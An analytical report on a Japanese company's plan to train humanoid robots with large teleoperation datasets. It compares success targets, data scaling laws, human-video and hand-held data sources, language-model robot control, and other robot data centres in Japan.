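A camera image 640 pixels wide that covers 60 centimetres of table shows about one millimetre per pixel. A tightly fitting bearing can jam when it is off by much less than that, and the hand and the bearing usually hide the hole just before insertion. A force sensor in the wrist can detect errors the camera misses. If the bearing touches the left edge of its seat, the sensor registers a sideways push or a twist, and the robot can shift the bearing until the push or twist stops. Touch sensors in the fingertips detect where the bearing lies in the grip and whether it is starting to slip.

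A VLA that makes a new prediction every 0.8 seconds is too slow to use force and touch readings as they arrive, because the force can reach a damaging level within a few hundredths of a second. Robots therefore need a fast controller that lets them give way at the moment of contact, while the VLA uses the pattern of forces to decide whether to keep pushing, shift sideways or start again. Atom has not said how fast its robot will respond to force and touch.

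Google DeepMind's results with five-fingered hands suggest how difficult contact work can be. According to Humanoid.guide, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The hand and the object are the same in both tasks, but screwing a bulb in requires the robot to line up the thread first. This makes it much more like Atom's planned assembly work than picking parts from a bin.

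Muso Action plans a cheaper way to use the sensors. It would collect data with many sensors, train in two stages, and then run its warehouse robot with only an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The hope is that the model learns from the force data what a good grip looks like. This could work for picking, where small errors often do no harm, but it is less promising for tight fits, where nearly identical images can go with very different forces.

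### What a world model is for

A VLA answers the question of what to do next. A world model estimates what will happen if the robot does it:

*P(next images and robot state | current images and robot state, action)*

It can learn from the same recordings as the VLA, because each one contains the situation, the action and the situation that followed. Failed attempts are particularly useful. A recording of a dropped bearing shows what happens when the fingers open too early, even though it is a bad example for a VLA that copies actions.

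Engineers can use the predictions for planning. The VLA generates, say, 20 possible movements, the world model predicts the result of each, and the software picks the one that leaves the bearing closest to its slot. Engineers can also use the world model to test a new VLA before risking a real robot, or to produce more training examples. While the robot is working, a large gap between the predicted and measured force can indicate that the part has jammed.

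Errors also compound in world models. To look three seconds ahead, the model must predict from its own predictions, so a small mistake about how the bearing rolls may put the predicted bearing in the wrong corner of the tray. Planning can make this worse, because software that searches for the best predicted outcome will also find movements that look good only because the prediction is wrong. Contact is especially hard to predict, since a tenth of a millimetre can determine whether a part slides in or sticks.

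Highlanders, another company in Atom's programme, wants its world model to estimate contact forces, slipping and tilting while a humanoid aligns car parts, which is a narrower task than predicting entire scenes. Telexistence plans to use a world model alongside its VLA in shops and warehouses. Atom has not said whether its robot will use the world model while working or whether engineers will use it only for training and tests. The VLA can work without the world model, so a delay in developing the world model need not hold up Atom's first robots.

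### What recent models have achieved

Toyota Research Institute trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of its own tasks, and then adapted it to individual jobs. For each job, it also trained a second model from scratch on that job's demonstrations alone, for comparison. The evaluation is valuable because the researchers took unusual care to make this comparison fair. Robot companies often publish a video and a success rate without saying how they obtained it.

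The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition. The order was random, and the person running a trial did not know which model controlled the robot. Staff used a picture laid over the live camera image to help them put the objects back in the same places. A different group rechecked about 27% of the real-world trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

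Overall, the broadly trained model, once adapted, beat the one trained from scratch, and its advantage was clearer when the researchers changed the conditions. In simulation, it did significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. On a real-world task that involved setting a breakfast table, the model trained from scratch never succeeded. The adapted model got further through the steps with 15% of the task's demonstrations than the other did with all of them.

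In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the adapted model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. A model can do better on average and still fail badly at one task, which is a reason for Atom to publish results for each task.

Google DeepMind's latest test is closer to the work Atom has in mind. On 10 November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented the model of the same name as the company's most capable VLA. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, the humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Ifeng Tech's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled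 the arms and hands.

The task is kitting on real production lines. In Song's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apollo's maker, Apptronik, says that only a few weeks of additional training improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. Assembly's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoids at Berlin Assembly Plant* (2025) describes how Mercedes employees had earlier taught Apollo by teleoperation, but it is unclear whether those recordings helped to train the 2026 model.

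Google has not disclosed the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the robot worked, and the 96% covers only one type of job. Across more than 200 laboratory tasks, the company reports that success rates rose by 30–100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20–30% faster. A relative gain of 30% could mean an increase from 50% to 65%. Zhidongxi's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports, for example, that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

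The two sets of results are consistent, because a model trained for a narrow job can reach a high success rate on it and still fail often at other tasks that look no harder to a person.

### What Atom's success targets mean

Atom's success-rate targets are for the same two dates as its targets for robots and hours of data. The last column of the table shows how many times a robot would fail at each success rate in an eight-hour shift if it attempted one task a minute, or 480 tasks.

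| Deadline | Conditions | Target success rate | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Trained | 75% | 120 |
| August 2027 | Unseen | 60% | 192 |
| September 2029 | Trained | 90% | 48 |
| September 2029 | Unseen | 75% | 120 |

Even the best of these robots would fail once every ten minutes on average. At Google's 96% success rate, a robot would fail about 19 times in a shift. Atom's final target is lower than the rate Google reported for kitting almost three years earlier. Reaching it would be a weak result if Atom's benchmark is mainly simple picking, but a strong one if it includes many kinds of precise assembly.

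Nobody outside Atom can yet tell which it is, because the company will measure success on its own benchmark. The Toyota researchers note that they can easily raise or lower a success rate by changing how much the starting positions vary. They aimed for success rates around 50% by making their tasks hard, because differences between models are easier to see at that level. Atom plans to publish its benchmark, which would let others judge its difficulty and run their own robots on it.

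"Unseen" also needs a definition. It could mean a different table in the same room, or a warehouse with different lighting, different bins and parts the robot has never handled. At both dates, Atom expects the success rate to be 15 percentage points lower in unseen conditions than in trained ones. In 2029, this would mean two and a half times as many failures in a new place as in a familiar one, so a customer should not expect the 90% figure to hold on the day the robot arrives.

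The number of trials matters too. Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20. The observed rate is 90%, but a somewhat worse robot could have been lucky and a better one unlucky. Using the same assumption as the Toyota team, that every true success rate is equally likely before the test, one can calculate the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability:

| Result | Likely range of the true rate |
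|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |

After 200 trials, but not after 20, Atom could be sure that its robot was better than the 75% it wants by 2027. This assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions the robot will face, so 200 attempts with the same bearing in the same bin would give much less certainty than the table shows.

The definition of a task matters just as much. If a kit contains ten parts and the robot places each one correctly 90% of the time, it completes only 35% of kits without an error. At 96% per part, it completes 66%, and it needs almost 99% per part to complete 90%. Atom has not said whether it will count parts or whole kits.

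A success rate also leaves out how much help the robot needs and how long it takes. The intervention rate is the share of attempts in which a person has to step in, and the cycle time is how long one attempt takes. Suppose every failure stops the robot for three minutes while a person puts things right. The number of tasks the robot completes per hour is then

*60 × success rate / (cycle time + failure rate × 3)*

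with the cycle time in minutes.

| Success rate | Cycle time | Tasks completed per hour | Minutes of a person's time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 minute | 26 | 26 |
| 90% | 1 minute | 42 | 14 |
| 90% | 30 seconds | 68 | 23 |
| 96% | 1 minute | 51 | 6 |
| 96% | 2 minutes | 27 | 3 |

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time but takes two minutes per task completes fewer tasks per hour than one that succeeds 90% of the time and takes one minute. Speed is a weakness of current models. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes robots running Gemini Robotics 2 as still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. But the slow robot in the table needs so little attention that one person could look after many of them, if they did not all fail at once. A factory short of workers might prefer it, but a production line that needs a part every minute could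 not use it.

Some failures also cost far more than others. A robot that misses a bearing can try again. But if it puts the wrong bearing in the tray without detecting the mistake, it may cause a fault that nobody finds until the machine is finished. Two robots with the same 90% success rate could therefore be worth very different amounts to a customer.

Atom plans to measure intervention rate, cycle time, uptime and power consumption, but has set no public target for any of them. SB Intuitions, by contrast, wants its model to complete at least 80% of tasks alone and at least 95% with help from remote operators, while working at no less than half a person's speed. Atom's partner NSK, a bearing maker, will provide one of the production lines on which SB Intuitions tests its system, so NSK will be able to compare the two companies' robots directly.

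## How much data is needed, and whether teleoperation is the best source

Atom wants to grow its dataset from 10,000 valid hours to 150,000 in about two years. The expense makes sense only if fifteen times as much data produces a much better robot. Research since 2024 suggests that more data helps, often by a predictable amount. But each improvement takes more data than the last, and some of the best recent results started from data people recorded without a robot.

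### What a power law predicts

Researchers often find that a model's error shrinks by the same fraction every time they double its training data. This relationship is called a power law:

*error = k × D^(−α)*

D is the amount of data, k sets the starting level, and α determines how fast the error falls.

For example, Atom aims for a failure rate of 25% after 10,000 hours of data and 10% after 150,000, in conditions the robot has trained on. If the extra data were the only cause of the improvement, α would be about 0.34, and each doubling of the data would cut failures by about a fifth.

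| Valid hours | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 16% |
| 80,000 | 12% |
| 150,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 million | 5% |
| 135 million | 1% |

Increasing the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours prevents 5 failures per 100 attempts, but at 150,000 hours, another 10,000 would prevent only about 0.2. The targets for unseen conditions imply an even flatter curve, with α at about 0.17, so halving the failure rate would take more than 50 times as much data. Atom should also have a better robot and better training methods by 2029, so the improvement may not have to come entirely from more data.

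Other studies fit a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. These gains can't continue forever because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but over a limited range the two curves can look similar.

### Variety and volume

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) was an early search for such laws in robotics. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They focused on two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and tested the models only in rooms or with objects that were absent from the training data.

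Performance followed a rough power law in the number of rooms and objects, but not in the number of demonstrations. With 32 room-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Four people then collected data this way for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in a single afternoon. The robot succeeded in about 90% of attempts in unfamiliar rooms. But the power law predicted that raising the score for the mouse task from about 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many. Each model also learned only one task, so the study could not show how much data a general model needs.

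In November 2025, the American company Generalist AI reported similar laws for a model that handles many tasks. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a dataset of 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world, growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, Generalist AI would collect Atom's entire target for 2029 in 15 weeks. The company trained models on different amounts of this data, adapted them to 16 sets of tasks and measured how far their predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error fell on all 16 as the data grew. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving, so Atom will need a large enough model to benefit from its data.

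Engineers like prediction error because they can measure it without a robot, but the 2024 researchers found that it often did not match real performance. Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rates again rose with the amount of data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from models also trained on more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks being tested.

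*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) is the closest match to Atom's plan because its data came from robots. Success on 25 tasks rose steadily as the researchers increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was broadly the same on three types of robot. This range includes Atom's first milestone, but its upper end is less than a seventh of Atom's final target.

Longer series exist for first-person video, which shows a person's hands at work from roughly eye level. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of it, adapted each model with 50 robot demonstrations per task, and tested it on 50 simulated tasks. With one of their two model designs, the extra hours mainly helped the robot cope with change. Success in familiar scenes stayed between 87% and 89%, but it rose from 49% to 73% against new backgrounds, and from 22%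 to 43% when clutter, different lighting and a different table height were added.

### Why precise work needs more data

Atom plans to move from picking parts to assembling them, and the amount of data needed can rise steeply as the fit gets tighter. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a square peg into a square hole and varied the gap between them. Their fitted curve implies that halving the failure rate takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations with a 10-millimetre gap and 38 times as many with a 4-millimetre gap.

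They summarised the effect in a second formula:

*log N = m / (P − c) + n*

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, P is the gap, c is the tightest gap the system can manage, and m and n are fitted constants. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does N. For 90% success, the formula gives about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 millimetres but roughly 300,000 at 5. The paper does not specify the base of its logarithms, so these figures assume base 2, which keeps the fitted success rates between 0 and 100%. The 300,000 figure is a long extrapolation, because the training sets the team lists contain at most 2,000 demonstrations.

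For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. A bearing seat has a far tighter tolerance, so no number of demonstrations would be enough on this simulated system. But c also depends on the equipment, and adding a wrist camera or using a better demonstrator lowered it. A force sensor, which Xu and colleagues did not give the robot, might lower it further. For assembly, then, Atom could gain more from good force and touch sensors than from tens of thousands of extra hours of data.

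### What 150,000 hours at one site could achieve

If each demonstration lasts 20 seconds, 150,000 hours contain 27 million demonstrations. The 2024 study found little further benefit beyond 50 demonstrations per combination of place and object, so Atom would need 540,000 different combinations to use them all well. That number would be lower for harder tasks, which probably need more than 50 demonstrations per combination, and for longer ones, such as kitting a whole tray. Even so, it will be hard to get enough variety from a single building in Toyosu. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the related point that robot recordings resemble one another so closely that much of a dataset acts like repeated data.

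Ma and colleagues tested the effect of variety by comparing two series of datasets. In the first, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. In the second, even the smallest dataset covered all 2,288 tasks, so more hours added only more examples of the same tasks. Success rose faster in the first series, especially in unfamiliar scenes.

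Atom can create some of this variety at its own site. Its staff can change the parts, bins, lighting, table heights and backgrounds, and rebuild mock workstations every few weeks. Parts are the easiest to change, and the 2024 researchers found that their models adapted more easily to new objects than to new rooms. A single site is therefore better for preparing a robot for new parts in a familiar factory than for a new factory. Atom also plans to collect data at customers' workplaces, which could make up for this if customers allow it early enough.

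The results for first-person video give a rough idea of the possible gain. On the trends that Ma and colleagues measured with their two model designs, fifteen times as many hours would add about 9 to 19 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions and at most 5 in familiar ones. Atom wants to add 15 points in each. Its target for unfamiliar conditions, a rise from 60% to 75%, is ambitious but within the range. Its target for familiar conditions exceeds the trend but is still possible, because recordings of the actual robot doing the actual tasks should help more there than video of people. These estimates assume that variety keeps growing along with the hours.

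A robot that can do almost anything probably needs more than 150,000 hours of data. At a panel in September 2026, Tatsuya Matsushima, technology chief of AIRoA, suggested several hundred thousand hours of real-robot data as a rough guide for general pretraining, plus about ten times as much data from hand-held devices and even more first-person video. Matsushima added that nobody yet knows the right figure. Atom's narrower range of jobs should need less data, but Matsushima's estimate also makes teleoperation the smallest of the three sources.

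### Where else the data could come from

The main sources differ in how closely they match the robot and in how much they cost.

| Source | What it records | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | The robot's own images, joint angles, forces and commands | A person's natural speed and, usually, sense of touch | A robot and an operator for every hour |
| Hand-held gripper | The position and opening of the grip, with a close-up view | The robot's joints and balance, and usually separate fingers | A simple device and a person's time |
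| First-person video | Many places and tasks, with estimated hand movements | Contact force and the robot's body | Cameras and data cleaning |
| Simulation | Every position and movement in the simulated scene | Realistic touch and unforeseen physical effects | Building the scenes, then computing |
| Robots already at work | Real conditions and real failures | Jobs that robots cannot do yet | Robots good enough for customers to use |

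The best-known hand-held gripper is UMI, the Universal Manipulation Interface. A person does the task directly, holding a two-fingered gripper like the robot's, while a camera on the gripper records the view and software works out the gripper's path from the images. The person can feel the object through the handle and work in any room without bringing a robot. The researchers who used UMI in 2024 chose it because it was cheap and portable, and about 90% of their demonstrations were usable. However, the tracking can fail when the camera faces plain surfaces, and it introduces small errors, which matter more when fitting parts tightly together than when pouring water.

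Muso Action, which is developing the warehouse arm on a slider, plans to build its own gripper of this type. According to NEDO's summaries, it will collect data in three stages. People will first demonstrate with the gripper, then a robot will follow fixed rules, and finally the robot will combine rules with its trained model. Muso Action wants a million episodes a year. At 20 seconds each, that is about 5,600 hours, compared with the 67,000 a year that Atom needs between its two milestones. The method suits a simple arm with a gripper but would suit Atom less well, because demonstrations with a two-fingered device don't capture how five fingers work together.

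The telecoms company KDDI plans to use first-person video. Its target is 3,500 hours of data, including recordings from real shops, where staff will wear a camera while they work. Software will extract the hand's skeleton from the images and convert its path into robot joint movements. KDDI expects this to cost less than teleoperation. Its plan is closer to Atom's than Muso Action's is, because KDDI wants a VLA for five-fingered hands.

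Only some camera footage is usable, however. Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 of about 104,000 hours after removing clips with hidden hands, unreliable tracking or long pauses. Even at that rate, filming shop staff while they serve customers needs no extra labour, whereas Atom may pay an operator for almost three hours to get one valid hour of data.

The video also needs good estimates of how the hands moved. When Ma and colleagues trained a model only to predict future images, it succeeded in 13% of attempts against new backgrounds, compared with 35% when it also learned to predict hand movements for half of the video. A large archive of workplace video may therefore be much less useful without these estimates.

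In simulation, engineers can create thousands of arrangements without touching a robot, and they can get the exact position of every object from the software. At the September panel, Daisuke Okanohara of the AI company Preferred Networks said that simulation works best for varying the conditions of real recordings, and that simulating touch still needs research. Matsushima pointed out that buying furniture at IKEA can be quicker than modelling it realistically. Atom could use simulation to vary the appearance of its bins and shelves, but probably not to teach a robot how a jammed bearing feels.

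Robots already at work would supply the most relevant data of all, but only once Atom has trained its first robots some other way.

### The case for recording people instead

Generalist AI provides the strongest evidence against large-scale teleoperation. In April 2026, it introduced GEN-1, which it first trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from cheap devices that people wore while working, with no robot data. Engineers then adapted the model with about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99% at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a model without the first stage of training averaged 19%.

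Generalist AI argues that teleoperation produces slower, less fluid movements because operators lack force feedback, see poorly and deal with delay. Its GEN-1 model folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. GEN-1 also kitted car parts for over an hour without help, which is close to one of Atom's planned jobs. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99% success, and it chose which tasks to show.

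By August, the need for new data had fallen further. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model averaged 59% success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after one demonstration of each. With five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, success rose to 83%. A factory might accept more failures at first if staff could teach a new task in a morning.

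Academic results also favour human data for the first stage of training. *EgoScale* (2026) increased first-person data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The error in predicting human movements fell along an almost perfect log-linear curve, and performance on real robots improved as the error fell. *HumanScale* (2026) compares first-person video with the same number of hours of real-robot data. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, models trained first on human video predicted robot movements better, particularly on tasks missing from the later robot training.

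This does not make robot data unnecessary, since all of these teams used some. *Motus2* (2026) compared models on five robot-hand tasks, with 20 attempts at each. A model that started from human video succeeded in 51% of attempts on average. After further training on robot data, it averaged 84%, and its success at screwing in a light bulb rose from 55% to 90%. Ma and colleagues did the reverse, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data. Success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5% without any training on those tasks.

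These results favour getting most of the variety from people and a smaller amount of exact data from robots. Atom could do this without changing its robot by recording warehouse workers and using teleoperation only for what the recordings lack. Its published plan concentrates on teleoperation and, later, workplace data, and does not mention human video or hand-held grippers.

### How much force and the exact body matter

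Atom's best defence of teleoperation is that its tasks depend on five fingers, contact forces and a particular body. The argument about fingers has fairly good support. Ma and colleagues reduced each human hand to its position, its direction and one number for how far it was open, so their model could not learn how individual fingers moved. The data in *EgoStudy* (2026) did include fingertip positions, but adding more human video still improved predictions of wrist movements more than predictions of finger movements. Recordings from Atom's own hands should be especially useful for learning finger movements.

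The evidence on whether robots need force sensing is mixed. Xu and colleagues' results show that better sensors can make tighter fits possible. But robots can do more without force sensors than many specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after operators had demonstrated the tasks by teleoperation. The example therefore weakens the case for force sensors but supports the use of teleoperation.

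No study has yet trained the same model on thousands of hours of data with and without force readings and tested it on tight assembly. XNOVA, the company working on power tools, may provide part of the answer, because it plans to collect 3,000 hours of work with force data and measure how performance changes with the amount of data.

How much the exact body matters also depends on the stage of training. GEN-1 needed only about an hour on a robot to learn both the machine and the task, but it did not have to keep a two-legged body upright. Atom has good reason to collect robot data for whole-body movement and precise contact, but nobody has shown that it needs 150,000 hours.

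### Accepting some failures

According to NEDO's summary, SB Intuitions calls the pursuit of 100% success through enormous datasets a "capital game" that does not fit factories' need for cheap installation. It plans to collect about 10,000 hours of data from real robots and hand-held cameras, the same amount as Atom's first milestone, and then use failure prediction and remote operators to handle the remaining failures.

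SB Intuitions is targeting 80% success for the model alone and 95% with remote human help. Under the earlier power law, with a curve as steep as Atom's targets imply, raising the model's own success rate from 80% to 95% would take 60 times as much data, or 600,000 hours. With remote help, people would instead have to rescue 15 of every 100 attempts.

This only works if the software stops at least 15 of the 20 attempts that would otherwise fail, early enough for the operator to save them. If it also stops many attempts that would have succeeded, the operator becomes the bottleneck. Some failures, such as a cracked part, may give too little warning. SB Intuitions has set targets for this system but has not yet shown that it meets them on a production line.

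Remote help also costs money for as long as the robot runs, while a better model reduces the need for help on every robot that uses it. With three robots, paying an operator to step in now and then may be cheaper than collecting a huge dataset. With thousands, even a small improvement in the model could save enough to pay for a great deal of data. Atom can combine the two, because operators' interventions can also serve as training data. Atom would take less risk by collecting 10,000 hours, putting robots to work with remote help and then recording mostly the situations they handle poorly than by committing to 150,000 hours in advance.

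### Could a general language model control the robot?

A newer challenge comes from models not built for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised a task five times and kept only its notes and the code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

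Atom is aiming for a 60% success rate in unseen conditions after 10,000 hours of teleoperation. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 61% after five practice runs per task, though the two figures come from different tasks and one comes from a simulation. It also succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, which resembles factory work. Every model failed at other tasks. Over 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished loading a washing machine.

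Language models have improved quickly on real robots too. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among the systems it tracks, ahead of every model designed for robots. These results weaken the argument that a robot needs thousands of hours of recordings of its own body to learn physical work.

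Robots still succeed clearly less often when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects, according to QbitAI. But progress here has also been fast. Playground found that the leading system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

Speed and cost are stronger reasons to keep a specialised model for now. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, points to the long delays between commands while a language model runs and data travels over the internet. Playground projects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, but each task will take minutes and cost about $12. At that price, 480 tasks a shift would cost $5,760 per robot. Kitting is easier than the benchmark tasks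 and should cost less, and prices may fall, but a factory is unlikely to pay anywhere near that much for picking parts.

Language models and VLAs can also work together. In Anthropic's tests, described in *Frontier Red Team*, earlier language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. A language model could decide which parts belong in the tray and what to do when one is missing, while Atom's VLA does the picking and inserting. KDDI already plans to combine language models with a VLA in its shop robots. If Atom did the same, it would need fewer demonstrations of planning and recovery and could spend more of its robot time on grip, balance and tight fits.

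## Other robot data centres in Japan and China

Two sites for training humanoids began work in the Tokyo area on 26 August 2026, and they are easy to confuse. Atom runs the one in Toyosu. Japan Humanoid Robot Training & Implementation (J-HRTI), a group of companies, runs the Kanto Data Factory in Narashino. The two sites use different robots and have different rules on who gets the recordings. Atom is not among the members J-HRTI has named.

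### A centre shared by five companies

Yamazen's *日本初フィジカルAI学習データの収集拠点「J-HRTI 関東データファクトリー」本格稼働開始* (2026) names four of the five members: the machinery trader Yamazen, the herbal medicine maker Tsumura, the mailing and logistics company DMS, and Fuyo General Lease. INSOL-HIGH, a Tokyo company, acts as secretariat and runs the data platform.

The J-HRTI centre opened with 35 humanoids on about 1,400 square metres and has room for 40. Atom does not expect to have 30 robots until August 2027, according to *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*, NEDO's summary of Atom's government-backed project. J-HRTI could start with more because it uses Chinese-made humanoids, as Jiji Press reports, while Atom is still developing its own.

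Operators in Narashino wear VR headsets, and each robot has three cameras on its head and arms, according to News On Japan's *Five Japanese Companies Launch Physical AI Data Collection Center*. Specialists in a second area turn the video and joint data into training data. A third area reproduces the members' workplaces so that they can test and adjust the robots and record more data there.

J-HRTI has not published a target in hours. Its 35 robots would produce about 37,000 valid hours a year at the rate assumed above for Atom, 1,050 per robot. Yamazen's March release, *民間企業４社によるコンソーシアム「J-HRTI」を設立* (2026), describes a plan for about 100 operators, labellers and other workers for up to 50 robots, or two people per robot. At that ratio, Atom would need about 130 people to keep an average of 64 robots collecting, which fits the earlier estimate of 96 operators plus support staff.

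The Narashino project became smaller and fell behind schedule before the centre opened. In October 2025, Seisanzai Japan's *Yamazen joins humanoid robot AI training center project* reported that the organisers wanted ten companies, up to 50 robots and completion in spring 2026. By March 2026 they had four companies and were aiming for July. A few months' delay is not much for a new kind of facility, but Atom's timetable is more likely to slip because Atom also has to design a robot, which J-HRTI did not.

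The members pool their recordings, concentrating on tasks that several workplaces have in common. Carrying a box, for example, is similar work in a medicine factory and a mailing warehouse. If the five members split the cost equally, each pays for seven robots and receives data from 35. This is clearly worthwhile if most of the recordings are useful to every member. If only a fifth are useful to Tsumura, it gets no more useful data than it would from seven robots of its own, and it has to share the results.

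J-HRTI wants its robots to do simple jobs such as moving materials in real workplaces by March 2027, and to do a range of tasks about as well as people in fiscal 2028. Atom has a more cautious target of 90% success by September 2029. Customers who only need boxes moved may therefore be able to get a Chinese-made robot trained on Japanese data well before Atom starts commercial sales, which it plans for fiscal 2030.

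### Copies of shops and homes

Telexistence, which is developing a two-armed humanoid for shops and warehouses, also calls its planned site a "data foundry". According to NEDO's summaries, the company wants to build copies of real workplaces and run them in parallel. Such a site could have a row of identical shop shelves with a robot at each, all recording at once. Telexistence plans to set up the site by March 2027 and then collect data on a large scale, but it has not published the number of robots or hours of data.

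Robots need data to train, but they can't collect it in real shops until they have had some training. The copied shops are meant to solve this problem by getting a robot to the point where a retailer might allow a trial. The trial then supplies conditions that the copy lacks, such as shoppers in the way or a box left in the aisle. Telexistence intends to run repeated trials at customers' sites and use the recordings for further training, so retailers still have to let the robots in fairly early.

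Telexistence wants to keep its robots, data and models under Japanese control. It will share some of what it learns, but it has yet to agree with NEDO what to publish, how and when. Telexistence's technology chief, Sano, said at a September panel with AIRoA that the company could share basic movements such as gripping and carrying, which no company can afford to develop entirely alone, but would keep the data that gives it an advantage over competitors.

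MW, the housing company, has the plan closest to Atom's in size. Its AI Data Factory would have 50 booths and produce 50,000 hours of housework data a year, for a total of 150,000 hours by September 2029, which is also Atom's target for that month. MW has to work at almost full speed from the beginning to reach that total, while Atom expects to have only 10,000 hours by August 2027.

At MW, people will wear a device instead of a headset. It physically limits them to movements the robot can make, so the recordings contain only reaches and twists that the robot can repeat. This avoids the reach problem that Maniformer reports in humanoids. MW's robot will also hang from a ceiling rail, so it needs no balance data. Atom has to teach its robot to handle objects while standing on two legs, which makes each hour of Atom's data harder to produce.

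By September 2029, MW wants the robot to do five household chores with 90% success. If it divided its recordings evenly among them, each chore would get 30,000 hours. MW believes it needs its own data because foreign models are designed for spacious homes, and it puts their success rate in Japanese homes at about 60–70%. MW promises not to send video out of customers' houses. This protects privacy, but the factory will probably have to supply most of the variety that Atom hopes to get from workplaces.

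### Renting expertise and borrowing robots

FastLabel, the company behind OpenLUTRA, opened its Robot Training Center in October 2025, ten months before the Foundry. According to a sponsored article in Nikkei Business Online Special, clients work there with FastLabel's resident data-collection specialists. The robots include industrial arms, four-legged robots and semi-humanoids, which have a two-armed upper body on a wheeled base. FastLabel says it can finish a client's collection sooner because it has enough space to run several robots at once, but the article doesn't include the number of robots or hours.

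A company can therefore get robot data without building a site or hiring operators. The recordings from such projects probably stay with the clients who pay for them. However, FastLabel plans to publish some data from its project with NEDO, in which it is developing an inspection robot for power stations with Kyushu Electric Power. This data would come from a mock-up and from the Fukushima robot test field. FastLabel has not promised to publish recordings from a working power station, where security matters far more.

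GMO Internet Group's Humanoid Lab in Shibuya has a different purpose, which is to test robots on work such as carrying loads and lend them to companies that are considering buying one. Jiji Press' *GMO Opens R&D Base for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in April that the lab had ten humanoids of four types, all from Chinese makers, in about 1,250 square metres. GMO hopes to eventually have 100 robots and 100 engineers.

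GMO has not announced a data target or a plan to share recordings, so its lab is more a showroom and test site than a competitor to the Foundry. It could still affect Atom, because warehouse operators that borrow a humanoid for a few weeks learn which jobs a robot can do and how much its failures cost, and they will judge Atom's machine against that experience.

### How much data China's centres produce

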